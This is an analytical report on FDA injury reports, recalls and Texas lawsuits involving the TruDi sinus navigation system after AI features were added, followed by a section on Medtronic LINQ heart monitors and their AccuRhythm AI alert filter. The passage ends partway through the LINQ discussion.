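Calibration gives the system the tip's position relative to the sensor. If that position is wrong, the system can track the sensor perfectly and still show the tip in the wrong place. Such a fault could cause the same kinds of injury that appear in the TruDi reports. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve and a leak of cerebrospinal fluid among the possible consequences in one recall of wrongly calibrated TruDi suction instruments.

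TruDi can detect some interference from metal. Slight interference turns the on-screen crosshairs from green to yellow, and interference inside the main working area makes the instrument disappear from the scan. A surgeon probably gets no similar warning if a patch slips, because the sensor still works and the system has no independent way to check the alignment.

The usual check against a visible landmark can reveal most errors in an instrument's position, but not a wrong label elsewhere on the scan. To find a wrong label, the surgeon would have to compare it with the underlying image.

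The allegation that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments fits a fault in registration, tracking or calibration much better than it fits a segmentation error. This is a good reason to doubt that AI directly caused most of the reported injuries, but it does not rule AI out. Someone filling in a report after an injury may not know which part of the system failed. For example, a surgeon who got no alert near the brain might well report that the system showed the instrument in the wrong place, when the system had instead labeled the brain incorrectly.

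AI could also contribute to an injury indirectly. A surgeon who trusts automatic alerts might check landmarks less often and so miss a registration error. Or the software update that added the AI could have introduced an ordinary programming error into the tracking. The injury would then result from the update, but not from a mistake by the machine-learning algorithm.

### The injury reports

The FDA reports allege that at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Reuters briefly describes only four of them: one had a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, one had a punctured skull base and two had strokes.

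Reuters does not quote the text of these reports, give their numbers or include the manufacturer's conclusion about each case. Without the full records, readers cannot tell whether any of the surgeons had applied TruSeg or followed a route from TruPath. The records could also show how far the instrument was from its displayed position, and whether the manufacturer examined the equipment.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. The company is right that a report does not establish a cause. But its description is too narrow if, as Reuters found, most of the reports allege that TruDi gave the surgeon a wrong location, which is a specific complaint about the product even if it is mistaken.

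The injuries are known complications of sinus surgery, with or without AI. ENTtoday's *What Are Common Balloon Sinuplasty Complications* summarizes a study of 208 MAUDE reports on balloon sinuplasty devices from Acclarent and two other companies. The reports ran from 2008 to the start of 2019, well before TruDi had AI, and cerebrospinal fluid leaks were among the most common patient complications.

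Cerebrospinal fluid leaks also appear in recent reports on ENT navigation systems from all manufacturers. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), an automated summary of FDA data, counts 420 reports on these systems from July 2024 to June 2026. Of these, 404 were of malfunctions, 15 of injuries and one of a death. The leaks were the most common specific harm, with 13 cases.

Most of the 100 or more TruDi reports probably describe malfunctions without an injury, but Reuters gives no examples. In the BEUDAMED figures for ENT navigation systems in general, the most common problem code was for incorrect or imprecise results, with 93 entries. That code could cover both a wrong label on the brain and a badly calibrated suction tube. Problems with the program, the display and the sensors were also common.

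The manufacturer may also have had limited evidence for investigating the earlier injuries. TruDi V2 could save screenshots and video clips, but according to Innolitics, it could not archive patient data, a feature the manufacturer added in V3. If nobody saved the screen during an operation, investigators might have to rely on the surgeon's memory of where the icon was.

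## Whether the added AI explains the rise in TruDi reports

Before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. That rise is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. Surgeons probably used TruDi much more in the later period, and Acclarent recalled 1,543 wrongly calibrated instruments six weeks after it announced the AI. Neither the companies nor the FDA appears to have published the figures needed to separate these possible causes.

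### The yearly rates

Reuters says TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added AI. The eight reports from that period come to about 2.7 a year. If the later count ends in November 2025, as the count of injuries does, it covers about four years, or 25 reports a year. With the exact launch dates (April 2018 for TruDi and 30 September 2021 for the AI), the rates are 2.3 and 24 a year. Either way, reports became nine or ten times as frequent.

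Injuries rose roughly in line with the other reports. One of the eight early reports described an injury, and the 100 or more later ones described injuries to at least 10 people. A single early injury is too few to tell whether TruDi's faults became more or less dangerous.

Eleven injuries, one before the AI launch and ten after, are too few to rule out growth in use as the explanation for the increase. At a constant yearly rate, about five would be expected before the launch and six after, and a split at least as uneven as the actual one would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But if surgeons did three times as many TruDi operations a year after the launch, a split at least that uneven would happen about 27% of the time, with no change in the risk per operation.

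### Growth in use

This example uses invented numbers of systems to show how much growth in use affects the report rate. If hospitals had an average of 50 TruDi systems during the three years before AI was added, that would be 150 system-years (a system-year is one system in use for one year). Eight reports would then be a rate of 5.3 per 100 system-years. The table shows the rate for the four years after AI was added, assuming 100 reports and three different average numbers of systems.

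| Average number of systems after AI | System-years | Reports per 100 system-years | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 9.4 times as high |
| 150 | 600 | 16.7 | 3.1 times as high |
| 500 | 2,000 | 5.0 | Slightly lower |

With no growth, the rate rises more than ninefold. With tenfold growth, it falls slightly.

Figures for TruDi's use are not public, but its use must have grown from a very low level, since only two facilities used it on the first day. The early period also includes the spring of 2020, when US hospitals postponed many elective operations because of COVID-19.

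Recall records give some idea of how widely TruDi was later used. A 2023 recall covered 141 systems in 29 states and Washington, DC, but only those with a particular software version. A 2025 recall covered 1,198 adapters across the country, but a hospital may own several adapters for one system. Neither figure gives the total number of systems. Tenfold growth in average use is plausible, but these records can't confirm it.

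The number of operations would be a better measure than the number of systems. US surgeons perform more than 250,000 sinus operations a year, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*. If they used TruDi in 5% of them, 25 reports a year would be one for every 500 TruDi operations.

Growth can also bring in less experienced users, who may get worse results from the same equipment. Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, found that TruDi's average error was 1.5 mm when trainees did the registration and 0.81 mm when senior surgeons did. Surgeons at hospitals new to TruDi may go through a similar learning period.

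### New instruments and harder operations

TruDi also came to support more instruments. The FDA cleared its suction instruments in July 2018, a probe in March 2020 and a curette, a small scraping tool, in August 2020, according to Innolitics. The curette was therefore available for only about the last 13 months before the AI launch and for the whole period after it. Version 3 added support for more instruments in 2023. Each new instrument needs its own calibration, which is another possible source of error.

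The operations may have become riskier too. The FDA extended TruDi to skull base surgery in January 2020, about halfway through the period before the AI was added. Surgeons there work even closer to the brain and major arteries, so the same error on the screen can do more harm.

### The five recalls

Acclarent and its later owner, Integra LifeSciences, have recalled TruDi products at least five times. The FDA put all five recalls in class II. The table uses the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) and RegDataLab's republished records of the 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2025 recalls.

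| Start of recall | Product | Quantity | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 with a 0-degree tip, plus others with angled tips | Poor calibration made the screen show the tip pointing the wrong way |
| 12 November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration could make the displayed location inaccurate |
| 21 September 2023 | Software V2.3.1, when used with a TruDi curette | 141 systems | The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place |
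| 9 July 2024 | Suction instruments with a 0-degree tip | 265 | Wrong calibration could make the screen show the tip in the wrong place |
| 3 October 2025 | Adapters for connecting instruments | 1,198 | Some combinations of adapter and patient tracker might not meet the accuracy specification |

The 2019 recall came two and a half years before the AI launch, so even without AI, TruDi could mislead surgeons about an instrument. RecallCheck's *Acclarent, Inc* lists the recall as three records, one for each tip angle.

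The November 2021 recall matters most for the before-and-after comparison. The lot numbers appear to begin with the date of manufacture. If so, Acclarent made the recalled instruments between March 2019 and July 2021, before it launched the AI. The earliest lot would date from six days after the company began its first recall for poor calibration.

Acclarent warned that the fault could cause injuries, including damage to the carotid artery. After such a warning, a surgeon who had earlier dismissed a small mismatch on the screen might well have reported it. The company would also have found it hard to treat similar complaints as too minor to report. Any resulting reports would count as "after AI", even though the fault predated the AI.

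Of the five recalls, the FDA attributes only the one from 2023 to software. It listed the cause as "Software Design Change", without identifying the change or mentioning AI, and it can revise a cause until it closes the recall. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with the affected systems until they had installed version 2.3.2. The company warned of longer operations, leaks of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the skull base.

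This fault probably did not come from the machine-learning algorithm, which labels anatomy on the scan. A labeling error would appear with any instrument, but this problem occurred with only two models of curette. A likelier cause is a wrong value in the software for the position of the curette's tip relative to its sensor. Version 2.3.1 also did not introduce the AI features, which were already in version 2.3. Still, the recall shows that a software change could make TruDi display an instrument in the wrong place. An earlier update that added AI could have caused a similar error, though no recall record describes one.

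The 2024 and 2025 recalls concerned hardware. The lot numbers suggest that Acclarent made the suction instruments in the 2024 recall between August and October 2023, so they could have contributed only to later reports. The adapter recall began in October 2025, near the end of the count, but some of the adapters may have been in use for years.

Most of the TruDi injury reports allege location errors like those in the recalls, so the faults behind the recalls are a known possible cause that does not involve AI. It is unclear how many of the reports those faults explain, because Reuters did not publish the instruments or software versions involved.

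### TruDi's accuracy in surgery after the AI launch

If the new software had made TruDi generally less accurate, measurements during operations should show it. Allen and colleagues made 98 measurements in 20 patients between August and December 2022, using version 2.3. The surgeon rested an instrument against bone and saved a picture of its displayed position. The researchers then used TruDi's records of the operation to measure the gap between that position and the bone.

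The average error was 0.93 mm, and 80% of the errors were 1 mm or less. This is slightly better than the 1.1 mm the company had reported for version 2 in simulated use, although the methods differed. Some errors reached 3 mm. The researchers suggested possible causes including disturbances in the magnetic field, human error, hardware failure and mistakes by the registration software.

The study is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy in every operation. It can't rule out a rare fault, because a problem in one operation in 500 would probably not appear among 20 patients. The surgeons used a probe for 83% of the measurements, a curette for 11% and a suction instrument for 6%, so the study barely tested the kinds of instrument in the recalls. It did not test whether the AI labeled anatomy correctly.

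### Reporting habits, publicity and lawsuits

Reports can increase because a company changes how it decides what it must report. Manufacturers file nearly all the reports in MAUDE, so the count could have risen substantially if Acclarent decided to treat every complaint about accuracy as a reportable malfunction. Integra may also have applied a different standard after it took over in 2024. Monthly figures would help, since a sudden jump in 2024 would suggest a change of policy, while a gradual rise would better fit growth in use.

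Recalls can also directly encourage reporting. In its 2023 notice, Acclarent asked customers to phone in any problems with the curette and the navigation system.

Lawsuits probably account for very few of the reports. A company that learns of an injury from a patient's lawyer has to consider reporting it, but Reuters describes only two TruDi lawsuits. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has advertised for TruDi patients, but its page refers to October 2025, so it can't have had much effect on a count that ended the next month. Reuters' own article appeared after the count ended. Publicity could have a much larger effect on reports from 2026 onward, and a longer comparison would need to allow for that.

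### The date of the AI launch

Acclarent announced the AI features on 30 September 2021. But a lawyer for Erin Ralph, one of the two patients suing over TruDi, told a Texas court that the company had added AI "a couple of years before" Ralph's operation in June 2022. The remark appears in an appeals court opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). Taken literally, the remark dates the change to about mid-2020. The lawyer may have meant TruDi's second version, which the FDA cleared in January 2020.

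The company's announcement is better evidence because it dates from the launch and describes the features as new. Reports would still have risen if the earlier date were correct. Even if all eight early reports came before mid-2020, the rate would have increased from 3.7 a year to about 18.

A bigger problem is that neither date shows when individual hospitals installed the new software. Some may have used the old version for months after the launch, and surgeons with the new version could leave the AI features off. So "after AI" means after the product launch, and includes operations in which AI had no role.

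### Integra's reply

Integra told Reuters that there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries, and that the reports show only that the device was in use.

Some complications would certainly occur during TruDi operations even if the device caused none of them. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 10,000 operations a year, and one patient in 200 had a serious complication regardless of the equipment. That would be 50 patients a year, many more than the two or three injured people a year in the TruDi reports.

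Surgeons also choose navigation for difficult cases. According to *Skull-Base Surgery*, the American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery endorses it for cases including repeat operations, distorted anatomy and disease next to the carotid artery. That review also cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) in which the odds of a major complication were about a third as high with navigation as without it. But *Evidence and evidence gaps in therapies of nasal obstruction and rhinosinusitis* found no trial that convincingly showed such a benefit.

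Integra's denial is much more convincing about the AI than about TruDi as a whole. None of the five recall records mentions AI, and TruDi apparently calculates an instrument's position without it. But the recalls are credible evidence that TruDi products could show surgeons the wrong location, and the companies listed some of the same injuries as possible results. This makes the allegations that TruDi showed wrong locations harder to dismiss as coincidence, though it does not prove that a fault injured any particular patient.

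Public evidence about AI is also lacking partly because the manufacturer has the records. It investigates complaints, and outsiders can see only what it includes in its reports or discloses in court.

### Misreadings of the TruDi figures

Some later coverage attributed the difference between the two counts to the AI. De Boer's *AI Enters the Operating Room*, on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, said the AI upgrade "triggered" a 1,250% increase in FDA injury reports.

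The arithmetic is wrong, since 100 is 1,250% of eight but only 1,150% more than eight. The figure also covers all reports, most of which were probably of malfunctions that hurt nobody. Reported injuries rose from one to at least 10, an increase of at least 900%, but a percentage means little with so small a starting number. Neither percentage is adjusted for the different lengths of the two periods or for growth in use. The word "triggered" also implies a cause that Reuters said it could not establish. Further down, the same article says the upgrade "coincided" with a tenfold increase in reports, which is much closer to what Reuters found.

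Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* makes a different mistake, dating the 2023 software recall to October 2025. The firm gives the correct recall number, Z-0127-2024, but the FDA posted that recall in October 2023. The firm may have confused it with the adapter recall, which did begin in October 2025. A reader could easily conclude that the software fault was new in 2025, two years after Acclarent announced a fix.

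### The data that would settle the question

The most useful figures would be the number of TruDi operations each month and the software version used in each operation. Researchers could then calculate reports per operation before and after each hospital installed the AI. Hospitals that updated late would provide a comparison group, because recalls and publicity would affect them at about the same time as hospitals that updated early. Reports per operation for rival systems would show whether reporting had increased across the field.

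Even then, a higher rate after the update could come from another change in the software. To test the AI, researchers would need to compare operations on the same software version with and without TruSeg, which labels the anatomy, and TruPath, which suggests a route. They would also have to account for surgeons turning these features on for harder cases.

Serious complications are so rare that the comparison would have to be large. A study would need about 4,700 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the complication rate from 0.5% to 1%. Errors in location or labeling are probably more common than injuries, so a study that measured those errors directly would need fewer patients.

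Investigators may be able to settle individual cases using TruDi's records. According to Allen and colleagues, the system keeps a detailed log of every procedure, which staff can export afterward. Engineers at Biosense Webster, Acclarent's former sister company, have software that can replay the log, but it is not on sale. If the logs from the operations in the injury reports survive, they could show where TruDi displayed the instrument, and perhaps whether the surgeon had turned on the AI features. Investigators could compare this with the patient's scans and the site of the injury. They would suspect a location error if TruDi displayed the instrument far from the injury, whereas a log showing the instrument in the right place but the artery beside it mislabeled would implicate the AI.

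## The two Texas stroke lawsuits

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, two of the patients in the TruDi injury reports, had strokes after balloon sinuplasties in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on them 11 months apart, using TruDi each time. Both women sued Acclarent, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. The suits were still in progress in February 2026, with no known ruling on whether the AI was at fault.

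### Erin Ralph's operation

Ralph had her operation at a Fort Worth hospital on 23 June 2022, a date AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) takes from a court filing. According to her suit, Dean was using TruDi to confirm where his instruments were, and the system "misled and misdirected" him. The suit alleges an injury to a carotid artery that led to a blood clot. Ralph's earlier court papers refer to the sphenoid sinus, which has a carotid artery on each side.

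Ralph's stroke became apparent only after she left the hospital. She went back and spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising page that Reuters quotes. In an interview more than a year later, Ralph said she had trouble walking without a brace and was still working to regain the use of her left arm.

### In re Acclarent

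Ralph investigated before she sued and saw three possible explanations for her injury. Dean might have been negligent. The doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread the signals or failed to pass them on. Or the navigation device might have been defective, particularly in its use of AI to show the surgeon where he was.

Texas's Rule 202 lets a court order sworn testimony before a lawsuit begins. On 15 August 2023 (the date given by Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*), Ralph petitioned a court in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, for pre-suit discovery. She wanted to question an Acclarent representative and see a wide range of company documents. She had already obtained a written statement from Dean and questioned a representative of the nerve-monitoring company, who indicated that everything seemed to be working properly.

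Ralph wanted to know who had supplied the AI and how Acclarent had decided to add it, and she asked for any reports Dean had sent the company about the AI misdirecting him. Her lawyer asked who had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses", which would be a question about the AI's labels. But the lawyer's main theory was that the AI could "misguide a surgeon", and TruDi apparently calculates an instrument's position without AI.

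The lawyer told the court that since Acclarent added AI, surgeons and hospitals had complained of surgeons ending up in the wrong places in the sinuses. The lawyer also said there had been a voluntary recall, with little explanation of the reason for it or of the effect of adding AI, but did not identify the recall. Acclarent had begun two recalls since the AI launch. Neither concerned the guidewire that surgeons use in a balloon sinuplasty, though the 2021 recall of suction instruments could matter if Dean also used one.

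The trial court granted Ralph's request on 29 April 2024. Acclarent could not file an ordinary appeal, so it asked for mandamus, an order from a higher court requiring a lower one to correct a clear abuse of its powers. On 7 June, three justices of the Court of Appeals in Fort Worth ruled for the company.

Under Rule 202, Ralph had to prove that the likely benefit of questioning Acclarent outweighed the burden and expense. Justice Walker wrote in the opinion that her petition mostly repeated the rule's wording. Even if her lawyer's statements at the hearing counted as evidence, they did not help her, because they suggested that she already had evidence of a defect. Acclarent had also offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier and giving information on whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI. Ralph's lawyer insisted on a deposition (sworn questioning) but did not support the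 claim that the written statement would be inadequate.

The court did not consider whether TruDi was defective, so its decision is not evidence either way about the AI's safety. The statement could have helped establish what the FDA knew about the AI, but it is unclear whether Acclarent ever provided it.

Yeary, writing on the *Drug & Device Law* blog, welcomed the ruling and argued that plaintiffs should be committed enough to sue before they see a company's files. But Acclarent had information Ralph needed to decide whether an expensive lawsuit was worthwhile, and the ruling left her only two weeks before the time limit on her claim, which her lawyer gave as 21 June 2024. If she sued, she could still demand documents and testimony.

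Ralph sued Acclarent and other defendants in 2024, in the 134th District Court of Dallas County. Dean was not a defendant as of January 2025, when Ralph's lawyers filed a motion to compel him to provide evidence as a nonparty.

### Donna Fernihough's operation

Fernihough had her operation on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). She had a stroke the same day. She sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth, alleging that a carotid artery "blew" and that blood sprayed "all over", including onto an Acclarent representative who was watching the surgery.

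Carotid injuries are so rare in sinus surgery that two in 11 months among one surgeon's patients are striking. But both operations involved the same surgeon and navigation system, so the injuries alone cannot show which was responsible, if either was. Both injuries could also have happened by chance. For example, if such an injury happened in one sinus operation in 1,000, a surgeon who did 300 operations a year would have about a 3% chance of two or more in 11 months. About 30 of every 1,000 such surgeons would then have two or more in that time, even with no device fault or unusual lack of skill.

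### The allegations about Acclarent's decision to add AI

Fernihough's suit makes the more detailed claims about how AI was added to TruDi. It alleges that Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, pushed for AI in 2021 so the company could advertise new technology. According to the suit, Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan, and he warned them of unresolved issues. The company then allegedly lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market quickly.

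Reuters could not independently verify any of the allegations in either suit. The table gives the main ones and the public evidence on each.

| Allegation | Suit | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon | Ralph | Her lawyer described Dean's records in court, but a protective order kept reporters from seeing them |
| Acclarent added AI "as a marketing tool" | Fernihough | Acclarent did advertise the AI, which does not show why it was added; Hopkins did not respond to Reuters |
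| Dean warned Hopkins and Acclarent about unresolved issues | Fernihough | Reuters could not establish whether he did; Dean's lawyer would not comment |
| The goal was "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology | Fernihough | None; a protective order covers the material her lawyers submitted in support of her claims |
| Acclarent knew or should have known that AI made TruDi less reliable | Fernihough | FDA reports and recalls show complaints about location errors, but do not link them to AI |

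A company can add a feature for marketing reasons and still test it properly, so the first claim about Hopkins would matter mainly as evidence of a motive for the alleged rush. The warning would be much stronger evidence, especially if an email or meeting record showed which problems Dean raised and whether Acclarent fixed them before launch.

The 80% figure sounds alarming, but its meaning depends on what the company was measuring. It probably does not refer to the location of instruments, for which TruDi's accuracy specification is in millimeters. A percentage would make more sense for the AI's labels on the scan. Engineers often score such labels with the Dice coefficient:

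Dice = 2 × (volume that both the software and a specialist marked) / (volume the software marked + volume the specialist marked)

A score of 100% means that the two marked the same region. On a cross-section of an artery 5 mm wide, a label of the right size and shape would score about 80% if it were 0.8 mm too far to one side. That error is smaller than the 2 mm in TruDi's location specification. But if 80% instead meant that the software labeled the artery correctly in four patients out of five, the fifth could have a dangerously wrong label. The allegation is also about a goal, and the software may have performed better or worse.

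### Acclarent's defense

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. It also says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it.

FDA records partly support the distribution argument. They show that Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company at the time, applied for clearance of TruDi's second and third versions. But Acclarent announced the AI features under its own name and recalled TruDi products.

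Texas law generally protects a company that sells a product but did not make it. The exceptions include a seller that took part in the design, or that knew, when it supplied the product, of the defect that harmed the customer. Fernihough's claims about Hopkins and the warning could therefore matter even if Acclarent wrote none of the software. If Hopkins decided that TruDi should have AI and helped set its accuracy goal, Acclarent would find it harder to present itself as only a distributor. If Acclarent's defense succeeds, Fernihough can still pursue the manufacturers she is suing.

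### The surgeon's ties to Acclarent

Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014. He received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from the company through 2024, according to Open Payments, a federal database of companies' payments to doctors. At least $135,000 of that related to TruDi. Ralph's lawyer told the court that Dean was Acclarent's highest-paid consultant and researcher, but the appeals court opinion contains no figures supporting this.

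Dean also worked with other companies. ProPublica's *Dollars for Docs* lists $139,984 in payments to him from eight companies in 2018, the year TruDi went on sale.

Dean's lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing litigation. Integra said that Dean is no longer a TruDi consultant and that its payments to him since it bought Acclarent were for meals.

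The payments complicate Dean's role as a witness. Blaming TruDi would help protect his reputation as a surgeon, but defending it would help a company that paid him for years. Device companies often pay surgeons for advice and training, and the payments are not evidence that Dean did anything wrong.

The alleged warning could also hurt Fernihough's case. If Dean had serious doubts about the AI in 2021, a jury may wonder why he used TruDi on her in 2023, after Ralph's stroke. He may have believed the company had fixed the problems, or he may have left the AI features off. In Texas, a device company generally has a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient directly, so a claim that Acclarent failed to warn of a danger would be weaker if Dean already knew about it.

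### What the plaintiffs must prove

To show that AI caused one of the injuries, a plaintiff would need evidence for each of these steps:

1. The hospital had installed the AI software, and Dean used it during the operation.
2. The AI made a relevant mistake, such as labeling the artery incorrectly or drawing a dangerous route.
3. Dean relied on that mistake.
4. He would have avoided the artery if the AI had worked correctly or had not been there.
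5. The injury to the artery caused the stroke.

The last step may be the easiest, because a stroke is a known result of a carotid injury. The first four depend heavily on TruDi's logs and Dean's testimony. According to Ralph's lawyer, the surgeon's notes suggested that he did not realize he was close to the carotid artery "in either instance". The second "instance" may have been Fernihough's operation, which took place before the hearing. If that is accurate, his not realizing could be explained by a wrong location on the screen, a missing AI alert or a mistake by the surgeon.

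In Texas, a plaintiff who claims a product was defectively designed must also show that a safer alternative design was feasible. One of the suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the company added AI, so the earlier version could serve as that alternative. This argument would be strong if the AI had mislabeled the artery, but weak if the navigation system had been poorly aligned with the patient's scan, because the earlier version could have had the same problem.

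Expert witnesses would have to explain the mechanism and rule out other plausible causes. A federal judge can dismiss a case earlier if the complaint does not explain how the defect led to the injury. In April 2026 a judge in Illinois dismissed a suit over an allegedly defective breathing tube for this reason, according to Mealey's *Wrongful Death Case Dismissed For Failure To State Claim Against Device Maker* (2026).

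Ralph and Fernihough could win without proving that AI was involved. If a badly calibrated instrument had misled Dean, for example, a jury could find TruDi defective for that reason alone. A win for either plaintiff would therefore be good evidence about AI only if the court's findings or the trial evidence identified the AI as the cause, and a settlement would probably provide even less evidence.

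Bishop asks how courts will divide liability among the company that supplies the AI, the manufacturer that adopts it and the healthcare provider. Texas juries can assign a percentage of the responsibility to each, even those the plaintiff has not sued, so a jury could blame both the system and the surgeon. Plaintiffs have a financial reason to focus on the companies because Texas limits what a patient can recover from doctors for pain, disfigurement and other noneconomic harm to $250,000, and that limit does not apply to product claims against manufacturers.

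### Federal preemption

Ralph's lawyer feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and argue that federal law preempted her claim by overriding the Texas law that lets patients sue over defective products.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal device law blocks state claims that would impose requirements different from, or in addition to, the federal ones (Crowell & Moring, *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch*, 2009). The case concerned a balloon catheter whose own safety and effectiveness the FDA had reviewed before granting premarket approval. A jury that found the catheter's design unsafe would in effect be demanding a different design from the one the FDA had approved.

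TruDi reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on its similarity to earlier devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker part that had come to market the same way, partly because the FDA had not required a particular design when it found the part equivalent to earlier ones. Preemption is therefore a much weaker defense for TruDi than it would be for a device with premarket approval. If the FDA did not review the AI features before their launch, there is even less reason to think it required the companies to design them in a particular way.

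Preemption could still limit what the plaintiffs can argue. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred state claims that a company had deceived the FDA to obtain clearance. Patients also cannot sue just to enforce the FDA's rules. A claim that the companies should have sought a new clearance for the AI would therefore probably fail on its own, even if they should have. Ralph and Fernihough have a better chance arguing that the product itself was unsafe.

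### Where the cases stand

Ralph had feared a quick defeat in federal court, but her case was still in state court in January 2025, seven months after the time limit she had worried about. Reuters described both suits as ongoing in February 2026.

Two days after the Reuters article, Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported on a Fort Worth case that is almost certainly Fernihough's. One side had asked the judge to order the other to provide evidence. The judge urged them to resolve the evidence dispute themselves and warned of the possible dangers if they didn't. The woman sued for negligence, which concerns how carefully a company acted, and strict product liability, which concerns whether the product was defective, however careful the company was.

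Neither case has had a publicly reported verdict, settlement or dismissal since then, but their status in December 2026 is uncertain because injury suits often settle privately without news coverage. More patients may sue, since Morgan & Morgan has been seeking TruDi clients.

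## Reports on Medtronic heart monitors and Sonio fetal ultrasound software

Besides the TruDi cases, Reuters describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and one report that the ultrasound program Sonio Detect mislabeled parts of a fetus. The AI in both products could cause the alleged errors, although a heart monitor can also miss a rhythm before its data reach the AI.

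### How a LINQ monitor detects an abnormal rhythm

A LINQ monitor is a small implant that a doctor inserts under the skin of the chest. The newer model, LINQ II, is 45 mm long and weighs 3.4 grams, according to Medtronic's *LINQ II insertable cardiac monitor*. Two electrodes on the implant continuously record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG), but the monitor does not treat the heart. Doctors use these monitors for patients with unexplained fainting or strokes, because the abnormal rhythm responsible may occur only once in several months.

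Each heartbeat produces a tall spike on the ECG, and the monitor measures the time between spikes. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting together, and the beats come at irregular intervals. The P wave, a small bump that normally comes before each spike, also disappears. The older model, Reveal LINQ, looks for both signs and classifies the rhythm every two minutes, according to *Atrial fibrillation in cryptogenic stroke and TIA patients*. When it detects AF, it stores two minutes of ECG for a doctor to check. AF can cause clots to form in the heart, so a doctor who finds it after a stroke may prescribe a blood thinner.

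A pause is a long gap between heartbeats, often defined as three seconds or more. It can cause fainting, and some patients need a pacemaker. The monitor records a pause when it detects no R wave for a set time. If the patient's R waves are too small, the monitor may miss real beats and record a false pause. *Clinical evaluation of a small implantable cardiac monitor* cites a study in which 29% of Reveal LINQ patients had wrong detections during long-term use, and missed beats were a particular problem. The monitor can also miss a real pause if it counts electrical noise from a muscle as heartbeats.

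### Where AccuRhythm AI comes in

The AI runs on CareLink, Medtronic's online monitoring network, not in the implant. The implant sends its recordings to a phone app or a bedside unit, which passes them on to CareLink. There, a set of deep-learning programs called AccuRhythm AI examines the ECG of each AF episode or pause that the implant has detected. Medtronic trained these programs on more than a million ECGs labeled by experts, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025).

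The AI hides from the clinic any episodes it classifies as false, and passes on those it classifies as true or cannot classify. Some episodes reach the clinic regardless of the AI's classification. These include AF lasting more than an hour, episodes that coincide with symptoms, and infrequent pauses, according to *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026).

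AccuRhythm AI can therefore only remove alerts, and it cannot find an episode that the implant missed. It also does not examine other kinds of abnormal rhythm, such as a dangerously fast rhythm in the lower chambers. Medtronic warns that the system may classify a true episode as false and suppress it in remote monitoring.

Medtronic accepts this risk because false alerts take up a lot of a clinic's time. Katapadi and colleagues studied 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics and counted the alerts that technicians dismissed as false, repetitive or otherwise not worth sending to a doctor. LINQ II patients averaged 3.5 of these alerts a year, compared with 7.2 for patients with another Medtronic monitor. At an estimated 11.3 minutes of staff time per alert, a clinic with 600 patients would save about 400 hours a year. Medtronic paid the journal's open-access fee and employed two of the authors. The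 study did not measure how many real episodes the AI had hidden.

### How often the filter removes real alerts

Validation tests compare the AI's classifications with those of experts. The table gives the results from Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms*, but the AF figure for LINQ II is a more exact one from Katapadi and colleagues. The results for the first AF version come from Medtronic's LINQ II brochure.

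| Monitor and type of alert | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|
| LINQ II, AF (first version) | 74.1% | 99.3% |
| LINQ II, AF (second version) | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| LINQ II, pause | 97.4% | 100% |
| Reveal LINQ, AF | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Reveal LINQ, pause | 78.4% | 99.9% |

The share of true alerts kept is the filter's sensitivity:

Sensitivity = true alerts kept / all true alerts the AI received

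Suppose LINQ II monitors send 1,000 AF alerts, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. The second version would remove about 706 of the false alerts and two of the true ones, so the clinic would miss two real episodes of AF. The clinic would have 292 alerts to review instead of 1,000, and 68% of them would be true, up from 20%.

For patients who often have AF, more of the alerts the filter removes would be true, even though the AI would be just as accurate. If 800 of the 1,000 alerts were true, the filter would remove about 176 false alerts and six true ones. About one in 29 removed alerts would be true, compared with about one in 440 in the first case.

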